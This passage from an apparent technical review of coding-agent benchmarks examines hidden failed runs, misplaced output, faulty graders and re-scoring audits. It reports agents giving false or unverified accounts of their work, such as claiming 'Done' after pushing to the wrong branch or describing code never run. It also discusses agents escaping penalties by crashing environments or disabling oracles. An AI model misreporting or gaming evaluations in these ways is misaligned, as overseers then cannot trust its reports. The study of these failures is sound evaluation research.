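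They looked for seven ways in which software can drop or disguise a failed run without telling the reader:

- The code turns a missing score into zero, so an error in the scoring function looks like failed work.
- A filter discards whole groups of runs if every run in the group has the same score.
- The program saves a result only after a clean exit, so an interrupted run disappears from the results file.
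- The average covers only the runs that reached the final calculation, with no count of the others.
- An error late in a run deletes the earlier turns as well.
- When a model acting as a judge gives an unreadable answer, the code assigns a fixed score.
- A training set includes only runs that the harness marked as correct, which passes the harness's errors on to the next model.

Masters and colleagues then rated each repository from 0 to 3. A rating of 3 means that hidden failures change the main published number, and 0 means that the software shows all failures next to its results. Eleven entries received a 3, 31 received a 2, nine received a 1 and none received a 0. There are 51 entries because the `simple-evals` repository has two scoring methods with different ratings.

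None of the 50 repositories showed the number of failed, crashed or skipped runs beside its main score, but some of them kept this information elsewhere. Two examples are the evaluation frameworks Inspect AI and HELM, which both received a 1. Inspect AI, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports errors for individual samples by default, but a commonly used setting lets an evaluation continue without a count of errors by type. With HELM, a reader can work out the number of missing results from the full output files.

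The repositories also differ in how they score a run that ends in an exception. The benchmark code for `aider`, a coding assistant, keeps the run in the total and gives it no credit, which lowers the score. WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, logs the exception and averages only the remaining runs. Readers can't tell from either headline score that a run crashed.

The audit is good evidence that the problem is common in well-known software, but it doesn't measure how common the problem is in general. Masters and colleagues chose the repositories to cover different categories rather than at random. Fifteen of the 50 are frameworks for training models, where dropping a group of runs with identical scores is often intentional, because such a group may give the model nothing to learn from. The ratings also describe what the code can do, so a repository can receive a 3 for a fault that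 rarely occurs.

### The SWE-bench case

SWE-bench is among the 11 entries with the worst rating, but the reason for that rating needs checking. According to Masters and colleagues, a run whose container fails counts as a failure, while a run that submits an empty patch (one with no proposed code changes) is left out of the score's denominator. If the published score worked this way, a system could raise its percentage by submitting nothing whenever it expected to fail.

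Another part of the same paper suggests that the published scores keep tasks with no patch in the denominator. Masters and colleagues compare two systems that both used GPT-4o on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. SWE-agent submitted no patch for 50 tasks, and Agentless submitted none for four. The paper reports a gap of 15.6 points between them, counting missing patches as failures. Leaving out the missing patches would give a gap of 13.3 points.

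The two accounts are consistent if the grading code skips empty patches because there is nothing to test, and the leaderboard later divides the number of solved tasks by 500. If so, the audit describes the grading code correctly but wrongly implies that an empty patch improves the leaderboard score. The leaderboard percentage still doesn't distinguish a container failure from an agent that submitted nothing, so readers can't tell from it how many runs were invalid.

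### A validity flag before the verdict

A harness can avoid most of this confusion by deciding whether a run is valid before it decides whether the run passed. It stores the answer as a separate value V, which is 1 for a valid run and 0 for an invalid one. Setting V takes three checks:

1. The setup finished without an error and the model service accepted at least one request from the agent. A refusal or an empty reply meets this condition, because the model had its chance.
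2. The service and the sandbox kept working until the agent stopped or reached its time limit.
3. The oracle can run, which the harness can test on a known-correct solution in a fresh container.

If a run fails a check for a reason outside the agent's control, the harness sets V to 0, records the reason and leaves the claim C and the oracle result O blank. Several of the audited repositories instead replace a missing result with zero, so readers can't tell from the score alone whether the work was bad or the grading never happened.

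The fabrication rate then covers only valid runs:

F = Σ VᵢCᵢ(1 − Oᵢ) / Σ Vᵢ

In the worked example, V is 0 for the 10 crashes and 1 for everything else, so the rate is 12/90, or 13%.

The order of the decisions protects against an accidental bias, because people tend to investigate failures and accept passes. Suppose an outage interrupts 10 of 100 runs after the agents have saved their files, and that four of those 10 pass, along with 45 of the other 90. Dropping all 10 interrupted runs gives a pass rate of 45/90, or 50%. Someone who checks only the failures for outages will drop six runs and keep the four passes, which gives 49/94, or 52%. The difference grows with the number of interruptions and always favours the system.

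The benchmark's developers should also publish a list of the invalid runs, giving the task, system, seed, reason and relevant log for each. Masters and colleagues propose a similar record, called a drops manifest, which accompanies a published score and lists the data used to calculate it, the filters applied and what was left out. They acknowledge that such a record can't prevent selective reporting, but it does allow others to detect it.

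With the list, a reader can work out how much the exclusions could change the results. In the example, the pass rate would be 49% if all 10 crashed runs had failed and 59% if all had passed. The fabrication rate would lie between 12% and 22%. If ranges like these overlap for two systems, the benchmark hasn't established which system is better.

Repeating an invalid run is usually better than dropping it, especially in a study like Deng's that compares systems on matched runs. Dropping one system's run leaves the other systems' runs on the same task and seed without a matching run from that system. The developers should set a maximum number of repeats in advance and publish every attempt, since otherwise they could keep repeating a run until it passed.

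Sometimes the records aren't good enough to set the flag. Desai and colleagues could not classify 79 of their 746 failed runs. In InfraBench, action logs exist for 515 of the 648 scheduled attempts, but for only one of the 36 attempts by Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Excluding every run without a log would remove nearly all of that system's results and reward products that log poorly. The flag needs a third value for unknown cases, and those runs should stay in the main score unless positive evidence shows that the evaluation software failed.

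### When the agent caused the crash

The main objection to excluding runs is that an agent could avoid being penalized for failures it caused. A coding agent can fill the disk, kill the process that monitors it or disconnect the network. If the harness then marks the run as invalid, the agent's worst mistakes don't count toward its score. An agent that often breaks its container would benefit from this rule even if it did so by accident.

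Gao and colleagues give their agents full administrator rights on live systems, so an agent can damage the system it is graded on. They repeat an attempt without scoring it only if the failure happens while the harness is preparing the environment or setting up the agent. Once the agent can act, the attempt counts. If the agent crashes or runs out of time, the grading program checks the state the agent left behind. If the agent has disabled a network interface, for example, the attempt loses credit for the checks that fail as a result. If the damage is so severe that the grading program can't run, the attempt scores zero.

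Under this rule, an agent can't get another attempt by breaking its environment. In Deng's launch failure, the harness would have repeated the runs or reported that they could not start, without recording a verdict.

The drawback of the rule is that it can penalize a system for failures it didn't cause. If the model provider has an outage 10 minutes into an attempt, the attempt still counts. With three attempts per task, as in InfraBench, one outage can noticeably lower a system's score on that task.

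A somewhat looser rule would excuse a failure after the start only if evidence outside the agent's control shows the cause. An error log kept by the model provider would qualify, as would a hardware fault that stopped several systems' runs on the same machine at once. A crash report written inside the agent's container would not, because the agent could have caused the crash or altered the report.

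Retries can also hide faults that occur before the agent starts. If a product's own installer fails one time in five, retrying without penalty hides a fault that its users would encounter. Publishing the number of failed starts for each system, separately from the pass rate, would reveal this.

Gao and colleagues assign a zero when the grading program can't run. That works for scoring completed work, but the run shouldn't automatically count as a fabrication. Suppose an agent announces that the database is repaired and leaves the machine unreachable. The oracle has not tested the claim, so O is unknown. Other evidence, such as the agent's last commands, may still show that the claim was false. Until someone has checked, the run belongs in a separate count of unverified claims. Publishing that count keeps the agent from escaping scrutiny by disabling the oracle.

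## Output files in the wrong place

A valid run can still get the wrong verdict because of misplaced output, which is correct work that the agent saved somewhere the oracle doesn't check.

### How a harness collects the work

Harnesses mainly use three methods, and each can miss correct work.

| Method | What the harness collects | Correct work it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed path | One named file or folder | The same file in another folder or under another name |
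| Repository diff | Changes to a code repository since the run began | New files that git doesn't track, edits outside the repository, work on another branch |
| Container snapshot | The files in the agent's container at the end | Work sent to another machine, programs that were still running |

Checking a fixed path is the simplest way to find an output file, but an agent can easily write the file elsewhere by accident. A file written to a relative path such as `urldedup.py` goes into the current working directory of the program that writes it. An agent's shell and file editor can have different working directories. If the agent moves to a subfolder in the shell and then creates the file with the editor, the file may end up in the folder where the agent program started.

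SWE-bench uses the diff method. It applies the agent's patch and runs the tests, as *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* notes. A patch is a list of changed lines, usually produced with the version-control program git, and the exact command determines which changes it includes. Plain `git diff` leaves out new files that the agent hasn't added to git, and it returns nothing if the agent has committed all its changes. Comparing the files with the starting commit recovers the committed changes but still omits untracked files. Adding every file to git before that comparison includes the untracked files too, except any on the repository's ignore list. None of these commands finds a fix that the agent committed to a second branch before switching back to the original one.

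An agent might also fix a bug by changing an installed library outside the repository. Its own tests then pass, but the patch is empty and the tests fail on a fresh copy of the project. The harness missed an edit, but the failure is still the agent's, because the user asked for a repair to the project and would hit the same bug on any other machine.

An agent can also leave necessary files out of its patch. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) describes four runs in which a MiniMax model repaired a parser that misread repeated division in units. In all four, the agent corrected the faulty grammar, regenerated the parser files and passed its local checks. Some of the runs still failed because of how the agent then handled the generated files. If it deleted them as clutter, the submitted patch no longer matched the code it had tested.

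Terminal-Bench runs its tests in the container as the agent left it. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes this as judging the final state of the file system. The tests open particular paths, so an agent that saves a file in the wrong folder can fail even though the file is still on disk. Someone can search a snapshot of the container for the file later, which isn't possible if the harness keeps only a patch.

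Some benchmarks require the agent to submit its work explicitly. *AgentSWE* does this when the task is to edit an existing product. The harness freezes the last submission it accepted, and an agent with no accepted submission delivers nothing. For tasks that create a new agent, the harness instead freezes the workspace as it stands at the end. DeepSeek-V4-Flash delivered on only four of the ten editing tasks. On most of the others, it worked until its budget ran out without submitting anything. Under the rule for creation tasks, the harness would have graded whatever the model had written.

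### One folder away

Suppose the harness starts the agent in `work`, and the instructions for the URL task specify a filename, `urldedup.py`, but no folder. The agent creates a `src` folder to keep the project tidy.

```
run-17/
└── work/                      the oracle imports from here
    ├── README.md
    └── src/
        ├── urldedup.py        a correct dedup function
        └── test_urldedup.py   the agent's own tests
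```

1. The agent runs its tests from `src`. Python searches the folder of the script it is running, finds `urldedup.py` next to the tests, and the tests pass.
2. The agent reports that `urldedup.py` is finished and its tests pass. Both statements are true.
3. The oracle starts in `work` and tries to import `urldedup`. Python doesn't search subfolders for it, so the import fails.
4. The harness combines the claim with the failed import and records a fabrication.

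If someone adds `work/src` to the list of folders that Python searches and runs the same oracle again, every test passes.

In this example, the error message at least shows that the module is missing. The fault would be harder to spot if `work` had contained a starter file, also called `urldedup.py`, with an empty function for the agent to fill in. The oracle would then import the starter file and report wrong answers, so the failed tests would look like evidence of bad code. The harness should therefore record the full path of the file it graded.

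### ReAct's run on the URL task

In Deng's development set, ReAct running a mid-tier coding model that Deng calls M1 had six true successes on seven tasks. The seventh run, on the URL task, received a fabrication verdict. During the audit, Deng pointed the oracle at the file's actual location, the code passed, and Deng relabelled the run `HARNESS_MISPLACED`.

The pass is good evidence that the code was correct, because Deng had already confirmed that this oracle rejects the obvious wrong answers. The correction also went against Deng's interests, since it removed ReAct's only fabrication with M1, and Autopilot already had none.

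The preprint doesn't give the file's path. It describes the location only as "non-conventional", which leaves open whether the task told the agent where to save the file. Saving it in an unexpected place is the agent's mistake only if the task specified a folder.

### When the location is the agent's own error

Two questions help to separate these cases. Did the task state the location? And would the user have found the work?

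The first question is whether the grading is fair to the agent. *Multi-step SWE* describes an instruction–verifier mismatch as a grading program checking something the instructions don't specify, or rejecting a solution they allow. A program that requires output in a folder the instructions don't name does both. Zhang and colleagues had agents write new grading programs for Terminal-Bench tasks, and told the agents not to require any path that the task didn't prescribe.

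A task can specify where code belongs without describing the location in prose, for example through a starter file with an empty function or an existing line of code that imports the missing module. *Multi-step SWE* gives agents public checks for many of its steps, so they can confirm their understanding of the instructions before the hidden tests run. If a public check imports the file from the same place the oracle does, an agent that runs the check will discover a misplaced file itself.

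The second question is whether the user would find the file. Someone who asked for `urldedup.py` would look in the project folder and at any path given in the agent's report, so they would find a file in `work/src` but probably not one in `/tmp` that the report never mentioned.

| Location stated | User would find the work | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Grade the file where it is and treat the first verdict as a harness artifact |
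| No | No | Count the task as failed and a claim of completion as false |
| Yes | Yes | Count the task as failed, but list the run separately from fabrications |
| Yes | No | Count the task as failed and a claim of completion as false |

People could reasonably disagree about how to score a file that is close to the stated location. If a nightly program imports `urldedup` from `work`, putting the file in `work/src` breaks the program, even if a person could easily find the file. But an agent that wrote "I put it in `src`" told the truth and made the mistake easy to fix. Listing such runs separately keeps the pass rate strict without labeling the agent's report false.

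On these tests, Deng's relabelling is right if the task gave only a file name and the file was somewhere in the project. If the task named the folder, the agent didn't follow an instruction, and whether "done" was a false claim depends on how hard the file was to find.

Judgements like this need a written rule, because even experienced annotators disagree about why a run failed. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) had two of them label 200 failed runs with 12 kinds of failure. Their agreement was 0.66 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. A model judge's agreement with the human labels was lower, at 0.51.

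### A branch that the pull request did not track

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* describes a real development session in which a user wanted an agent to update an existing pull request, a proposal to merge one branch of a project into another. The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done". The code was fine, and the claim was false only because the changes were in the wrong place.

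The agent had pushed a new branch to the main repository, but the pull request tracked a branch in a contributor's fork, a separate copy of the repository. The user noticed the problem because the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent first pushed to the expected branch name, which changed nothing. It then found the fork and pushed the merge commit there. A final check showed that the pull request contained the commit and could be merged.

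The user had named the pull request as the destination, looked there, and didn't find the work, so by both tests the error was the agent's. The commit itself didn't need fixing, so an oracle that checked the agent's branch might well have passed it. Relabelling the run on that basis would have been wrong, because the task was to get the change into the pull request.

In another session from the same study, the agent pushed a fix and said it was "already on that PR". The branch name was right this time, but the pull request had merged more than an hour before the agent wrote the fix, so the merged version didn't contain it. Scorers looking for misplaced work therefore need to check when it arrived as well as where it went.

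### A delivered file that the agent never ran

A file can also be in the right place but be the wrong version. In the *AgentSWE* run mentioned earlier, GPT-5.6 Sol delivered an agent for repairing code repositories and claimed that it produced the required reports for both practice cases, but the model had never run the delivered version. The harness records each delivery when it freezes it and confirms before grading that nothing has changed, so the harness is unlikely to have altered the file afterward. The model most likely edited the file after its last test.

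Running the oracle on an earlier version could show whether the model once had working code, but it wouldn't support a claim about the final version. Three other reports on creation tasks had the same fault, claiming that code worked or had passed a check when its final version had never run.

Sometimes the harness chooses which version of the model's work to deliver. On an optimization task, GPT-5.5 scored 40 in its third round, and 20 and 30 in later ones. The harness delivered the third round because it had the best practice score. The model's final report described safer file writing and better input handling, which it had added to a file in the fourth round, but the delivered copy of that file was identical to the starter code. To judge how far the model was at fault, a reader would need to know whether it had been told which round the harness would deliver.

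### Checking that the file exists

Veritas asks coding agents to write grading programs. If an agent crashes after writing one, the harness is supposed to rescue the file, but it checks only the path used for tau2-bench and two benchmarks that compare pairs of answers. Agents save their graders under other names for SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench and TB-Science (a similar benchmark for scientific computing), so the harness never rescues those files.

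Zhang and colleagues count a missing grader as wrong on every attempt it should have judged. On Terminal-Bench, four of the agent programs they compared each left between 34 and 57 of 189 attempts without a verdict. Some of those agents may have written nothing, but others may have left a finished file that the rescue rule missed.

As a precaution, a check runs before scoring. For tau2-bench, it confirms that the file exists and loads. If the file crashes, the agent gets one more attempt with the error message, and the new version replaces the old one only if it passes the check. The instructions also ask each agent to confirm that the file is at the required path and contains the required function. Zhang and colleagues tried changes to Veritas in 32 rounds and kept only four, including this instruction. The instruction improved agreement with the official graders, but the team accepted it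 without a significance test.

A benchmark for coding agents could use the same check to record "no file at the expected path" separately from a failed test. Offering another attempt is a bigger change, because it helps agents that don't follow instructions closely. A benchmark that allows it should offer it to every system on the same terms.

### Searching for misplaced work

Someone who expects an agent to do well will look harder for its misplaced files, so a search that starts after the verdict is known can favour that agent. The benchmark's developers should therefore write the search rule before the experiment and apply it to every rejected run of every system, including runs in which the agent didn't claim success. If the search finds correct work in one of those unclaimed runs, the run should be reclassified from an honest stall to an underclaim.

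For the URL task, the search rule might cover every file named exactly `urldedup.py` that the agent created or changed during the run. It would exclude installed packages and files the harness added. Requiring the exact name leaves out files misnamed because of a faulty plan, which is a different problem. For a repository task, the rule should also cover other branches and untracked files.

A search that covers too few places will miss correct work. *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) rechecked 10 fixes that a group of agents claimed to have made. One search covered two deployment folders and missed the relevant setting, which was in `database.py` in a third. In two other cases, the expected text was in the code but not in the file the agent had named. A text match only suggests where the work might be, so the oracle still has to run on what the search finds.

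The search should also be mechanical where possible. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes a model judge that confirmed an agent had sorted all nine files correctly. The judge still failed the run because it guessed that the real grader would check another directory. Comparing two recorded paths would have shown that the agent had worked in the directory the evaluation used.

The rule also has to say what happens when the search finds several files. Running the oracle on all of them and keeping the best result gives the agent extra attempts. If an agent leaves three different drafts and each has an independent 30% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.7³, or 66%. A fairer order is:

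1. Treat identical copies as one file.
2. If the agent's final message names a path, grade that file.
3. If the message names none and only one candidate remains, grade it.
4. If several different candidates remain, keep the original failure and mark its cause as unresolved.

The auditor should leave the oracle's tests unchanged and copy the chosen file, with any helper files it needs, to the expected location in a fresh container. Publishing the pass rates from before and after the search shows readers how much the result depends on it.

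## Errors in the grading program

The grading program can reject correct work or accept incorrect work even when the harness has found the right file. How such an error affects the verdict depends on whether the harness recorded a claim of success.

| Oracle's error | Success claimed | No success claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects correct work | A true success becomes a fabrication | An underclaim becomes an honest stall |
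| Accepts wrong work | A fabrication becomes a true success | An honest stall becomes an underclaim |

Rejecting correct work raises the measured fabrication rate and accepting wrong work lowers it, so the rate can look right even when many of the labels are wrong. Suppose a system claims success in 100 runs, and its work is correct in 80 of them. The grading program rejects 10% of the correct work and accepts 25% of the wrong work. It therefore labels 23 runs as fabrications, 8 with correct work and 15 with wrong work. The true number is 20, but 8 of the 23 labels are harness artifacts, and 5 real fabrications are counted as successes.

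As systems improve, a larger share of the fabrication verdicts are wrong. If the work is correct in 95 of the 100 runs and the oracle makes errors at the same rates, it produces about 13 fabrication verdicts, more than 70% of them on correct work.

### The repair of Terminal-Bench

Careful checking before release doesn't prevent these errors. People and language models had reviewed the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, and its developers had looked for ways to cheat the tests. Within months, its issue trackers contained more than 50 open reports of defects. Buchanan and colleagues then audited all 89 tasks with a workflow that combines agents and human maintainers:

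1. One agent collects the task's instructions, files and tests, along with records of earlier runs and reports from users.
2. A second agent checks this evidence against a rubric. It assigns the task a main type of defect, or none, and proposes a repair.
3. A third agent challenges that assessment. It also runs the reference solution, the known-correct answer that comes with the task.
4. The maintainers accept or reject the repair. The agents can't change the benchmark themselves.

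The maintainers repaired 28 tasks, nearly a third of the benchmark, and released the result as Terminal-Bench 2.1. Z.ai had already flagged 11 of the 28, public reports covered five, and the audit found 14. Two tasks appear in more than one of these groups.

In 16 of the 28 tasks (57%), the tests did not match the instructions. Twelve tasks (43%) were affected by drift, meaning that something outside the benchmark, such as a software package or a website, had changed since the benchmark's release. Eight (29%) had an environment problem, such as too little memory. The percentages add up to more than 100% because some tasks had more than one defect.

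Drift is the easiest of these to detect automatically, because every case in this audit broke the reference solution. Language models were much worse at recognising it. When three cheaper models labelled the tasks, their agreement on drift was only 0.21 to 0.41 (Cohen's kappa).

Making a task fairer doesn't necessarily make it easier. The tests for `query-optimize` required an unchanged database file, but the instructions didn't mention this. The maintainers kept the test, added the restriction to the instructions and changed the time limit. The pass rate then fell from 50.0% to 43.3%. The drop may be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that the unstated rule had caused many of the failures.

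Z.ai's earlier repairs usually told the agent what the tests would check. Buchanan and colleagues more often changed the tests to accept any correct solution, because describing what the tests check can give away part of the answer.

Pass rates rose on 17 of the repaired tasks, fell on ten and stayed the same on one. Five tasks produced 63% of the total change. Agents passed each of these five at most 15% of the time before the repair and more than half the time afterward. Buchanan and colleagues attribute these gains mainly to better tests, because the old tests had often rejected agents' valid solutions.

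That explanation fits some of the five tasks better than others. The maintainers changed only the tests of `polyglot-c-py` and `polyglot-rust-c`, and the pass rates rose from 5% to 80% and 67% respectively. An agent that truthfully reported success on the old versions would usually have received a fabrication verdict. For `caffe-cifar-10`, which went from 5% to 69%, the maintainers also changed the instructions, environment and resource limits. For `torch-tensor-parallelism`, they changed the instructions and the memory limit but not the tests.

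Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 systems on both versions. The largest gain was about 12 percentage points, but their fitted line predicts a gain of only about four points for a system that had scored 50%. The two weakest systems scored lower than before. The overall ranking changed little, with a rank correlation of 0.958. No system moved more than three places, and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 rose three.

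### How many defects an automated audit finds

The workflow flagged 35 tasks, and the maintainers repaired 20 of them, a precision of 57.1%. The maintainers repaired 28 tasks in total, so the workflow's recall was 71.4%. It missed eight defective tasks, even though the maintainers had used its findings to help decide what to repair.

Buchanan and colleagues ran a more independent test of the workflow on 34 randomly selected tasks from Harbor-Index, a collection of tasks from other benchmarks. The Harbor-Index team reviewed all 34 by hand and confirmed defects in 12 of the 14 tasks that the workflow had flagged. The team also found defects that the workflow had missed, including a wrong reference answer and a grading program that could give different results on the same work.

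A second automated audit had similar recall. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used an agent to examine 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent reported major defects in 25.7% of all tasks and 14.1% of coding tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, it found 14 of 21 issues that the maintainers had identified independently.

When Wang and colleagues removed the flagged tasks, average scores rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. This is weaker evidence that the tasks were faulty than a rise after repairing them would be, because removing difficult but sound tasks would also raise the average.

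### OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, partly because of its tests. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. OpenAI chose problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved over 64 attempts, so the sample was not random. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any issue they raised.

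They found serious flaws in 82 problems, or 59.4% of the sample. In 49 of these, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions that differed in detail from the original fix. One problem, from the code checker pylint, is to add support for Python type hints in diagrams. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description doesn't mention. An agent that solves the problem without creating a function with that name fails as soon as the tests load.

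In another 26 problems, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out. For example, one description from the mathematics library SymPy mentions a single bug in the function `nthroot_mod`, but the tests come from a code change that fixed three. An agent can fix the described bug and still fail. The remaining seven problems had other flaws.

The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited. If the other 362 had no flaws, the overall share would be 16%. The difficult problems matter most for fabrication verdicts, because a model can receive one only on a problem it fails. The best score OpenAI cites is 80.9%, which leaves about 95 failed problems, not many more than the 82 with known flaws.

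A model can pass a flawed problem if it remembers the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, GPT-5.2 mentioned a parameter called `edit_only` in its reasoning, which the tests required but the problem description didn't mention. A model that remembers such a detail is counted as a true success, while one that writes an equally good fix without it is counted as a fabrication.

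OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. According to *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter examined the instructions, tests and earlier attempts for the 731 public tasks and flagged 286. OpenAI then had the flagged tasks reviewed in two ways. In one review, investigator agents that could run the code examined the tasks and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken (27.4% of the public set). In the other, five software engineers reviewed each task, and they judged 249 broken (34.1%).

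OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. It could be too low, because the 445 tasks that passed the filter didn't get the same detailed review.

Some "broken" tasks have tests that are too strict or instructions that omit something the tests require, while others have tests that let incomplete fixes pass. This last problem was the engineers' most common choice for 9.4% of the public tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent review. Someone correcting a fabrication count therefore can't just subtract 30%.

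The forum post *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* reports a separate audit of the whole set and considers 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. That range is lower than OpenAI's, but it covers only tasks with ambiguous descriptions or overly narrow tests, not those with overly lenient tests.

### Wrong work that passes

Wrongly accepted solutions are harder to notice than wrongly rejected ones, because reviewers check passes less closely than failures. OpenAI's sample of SWE-bench Verified problems, for example, excluded every problem that o3 solved consistently.

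*From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a study of agents rebuilding old software, lists 28 defects in its own grading assets. Of these, 24 rejected correct work and two accepted wrong work. In all but one case, the researchers had first blamed the model.

One of the two lenient graders gave full marks on a fluid-dynamics task to a 134-line program that evaluated exact solutions printed in the task's specification. The program had no grid, the set of points on which such a simulation normally runs, and it always reported zero for a value meant to reveal errors. If an agent submitted this program and claimed to have built a working simulator, the benchmark would record a true success.

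The tests for the `overfull-hbox` task in Terminal-Bench 2.0 also accepted wrong outputs, because a broken environment left them without the correct data to compare against. The pass rate fell from 53.3% to 36.7% after the repair.

A benchmark can even credit an agent that does nothing. Zhu et al. (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that τ-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, counted empty responses as successes. An earlier version, *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), explains that the grading program checks the final state of a database and, on some tasks, looks for required text in the agent's replies. If a customer wants a refund on a non-refundable ticket, the agent should refuse and leave the database unchanged, but an agent that quits immediately also leaves it unchanged.

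In τ-bench as it stood in 2025, an agent that quit immediately passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. A coding benchmark has the same weakness if the starting files already pass the tests.

A grader that accepts failed runs can also hide a failed launch. If Deng's broken scripts had run on those airline tasks, the harness would have recorded a claim of success every time. The oracle would have accepted 38% of the runs as true successes, and the other 62% would have counted as fabrications. Those results look much more believable than the 100% fabrication rate that led Deng to discover the fault.

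Code can also pass the tests and be unfit to use. In August 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared test results with human review on 18 issues from two large open-source projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of its attempts. METR reviewed 15 of the attempts by hand and judged none ready to merge.

Most of that gap is not evidence of hidden fabrications. Only four of the 15 attempts passed the tests, and only one of those had incorrect core functionality. The other three had problems such as inadequate tests or missing documentation. In those three cases, an agent could correctly have said that it had implemented the feature, but not that its code was ready to merge.

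METR found incorrect core functionality in all 11 attempts that had failed the tests, so this sample contains no clear case of the tests wrongly rejecting an attempt. That differs sharply from OpenAI's findings. However, METR had selected issues with good tests, and 15 attempts by an early-2025 model are too few to generalise from.

### Control solutions

Developers can check for both kinds of error before any agent runs by giving the grading program solutions they already know are good or bad. It must pass the good ones and fail the bad ones.

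Deng used the obvious wrong answers to the trap tasks as bad controls. On `safe-path-join`, the obvious answer is to call Python's own function for joining paths:

```
os.path.join("/srv/files", "/etc/passwd")   # returns "/etc/passwd"
```

The second path begins with a slash, so Python discards the base folder and returns a path to a system file. An oracle that tests only ordinary file names would accept this solution. The bad control for the URL task is the one-line set.

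Deng also included partly correct solutions as controls. For a task that required evaluating user-supplied arithmetic, one control blocked Python's built-in functions but still let an attacker run code. Such controls are a harder check on the tests, which may catch an obvious mistake but miss a subtler one.

A full set of controls for the URL task could look like this:

| Control | Correct result | Oracle fault it can reveal |
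|---|---|---|
| Empty folder | Reject | Credit for doing nothing |
| One-line set | Reject | No tests with equivalent addresses |
| Handles capitals and slashes but not fragments | Reject | No tests with fragments |
| Reference solution | Accept | A broken test or environment |
| Correct solution written in a different way | Accept | Tests that depend on details of the reference |

The last row matters because developers often write the tests together with the reference solution. The original pylint fix contains `get_annotation`, so it passes the test that imports that name, and running it would never reveal that the test is too narrow.

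Deng's oracle for the thread-safe counter could have a similar problem. It runs 32 threads at once to check that the counter works, but it also searches the source code for an explicit synchronization tool, such as a lock. A correct counter built on a thread-safe queue might fail that search, depending on which tools it looks for.

In *SpecGuardBench*, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked four coding agents to write checks for 291 requirements. They ran the checks on a correct implementation, one that violated the requirement, and at least one valid alternative. No agent wrote fully correct checks, meaning checks that judged every implementation correctly, for more than 63% of the requirements. The checks caught most violations but often rejected permitted code because they copied details of the reference implementation the agents had been given. When that reference violated the requirement,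 the share of fully correct checks fell by 19 to 31 percentage points.

Poorly chosen controls can miss a grader's errors. *VerifierBench* (2026) examines 16 agent-written graders that rejected valid solutions. The agent had tested eight of them only on solutions that the faulty check happened to accept.

A poor grader can look excellent if it is tested only on submissions that should fail. Zhang and colleagues found that the graders Veritas generated for 33 Terminal-Bench tasks rejected the do-nothing control 97% of the time but accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. In official graders, they found that wrong acceptance was more common than wrong rejection. Both generated and official graders therefore need to be tested on submissions that should pass as well as ones that should fail.

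Developers should also run the good controls more than once. Some tests in *AuraForge* (2026), a study of security tests for coding agents, used time or memory limits that the project's own fix sometimes exceeded. If a sound solution fails 10% of the time, one run has a 10% chance of revealing the problem, while ten runs have a 65% chance. Where possible, a test can count a program's operations instead of timing them, which removes the variation between machines.

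### Why running the oracle again may not help

Rerunning the oracle on stored work can correct a verdict if the first run checked the wrong folder, but not if the test itself is faulty. For example, if a hidden test requires `dedup` to return a tuple, a correct function that returns a list will fail every time. Deng's audit doesn't account for such errors, because none of the four causes it assigns to fabrication verdicts is an error in the oracle.

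This matters for Deng's main result because SWE-bench Lite, whose tasks come from the original SWE-bench, accounts for 253 of StateFlow's 263 fabrication verdicts. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified because some of the original tests rejected correct fixes, and a later OpenAI audit found that many such tests remained in Verified. Deng describes bad controls for the trap tasks but no test of whether the SWE-bench Lite oracles accept valid alternatives. Most of StateFlow's rejected patches may well be wrong, but the published results don't show how many are.

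To find a faulty test, an auditor has to compare the failed check with the instructions the agent received. If the check requires something that the instructions and the existing code neither state nor imply, the failure doesn't show that the agent's claim was false.

If the maintainers correct the test, the auditor can use it to grade the stored files. If they change the instructions instead, as they did for `query-optimize`, the auditor needs new runs to score agents fairly, because the earlier agents did not receive the added requirement.

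## The re-scoring audit, step by step

A re-scoring audit applies the oracle again to stored runs and assigns a cause to each suspect verdict. It needs no new model output, which is useful for a study like Deng's. The preprint's instructions for repeating the main experiment rely on public substitute models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B. These would produce different work, so the original verdicts can be checked only against the stored runs.

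### Deng's four labels

Deng audited the development set with a script called `bench/rescore.sh`. It takes every run with a fabrication verdict and gives it one of four labels:

- `TRUE_FABRICATION` means that the agent wrote code in the expected work folder, the code is wrong or incomplete, and the system claimed to be done.
- `A3_PLAN_DEFECT` applies only to Autopilot. Every gate in the plan passed, but the gates don't cover what the goal asked for. "A3" is the preprint's name for the assumption that the plan covers the goal.
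- `HARNESS_MISPLACED` means that the code is somewhere else and passes when the oracle looks there.
- `EMPTY_CLAIM` means that the run left no Python files anywhere and the harness had inferred the claim from exit code 0.

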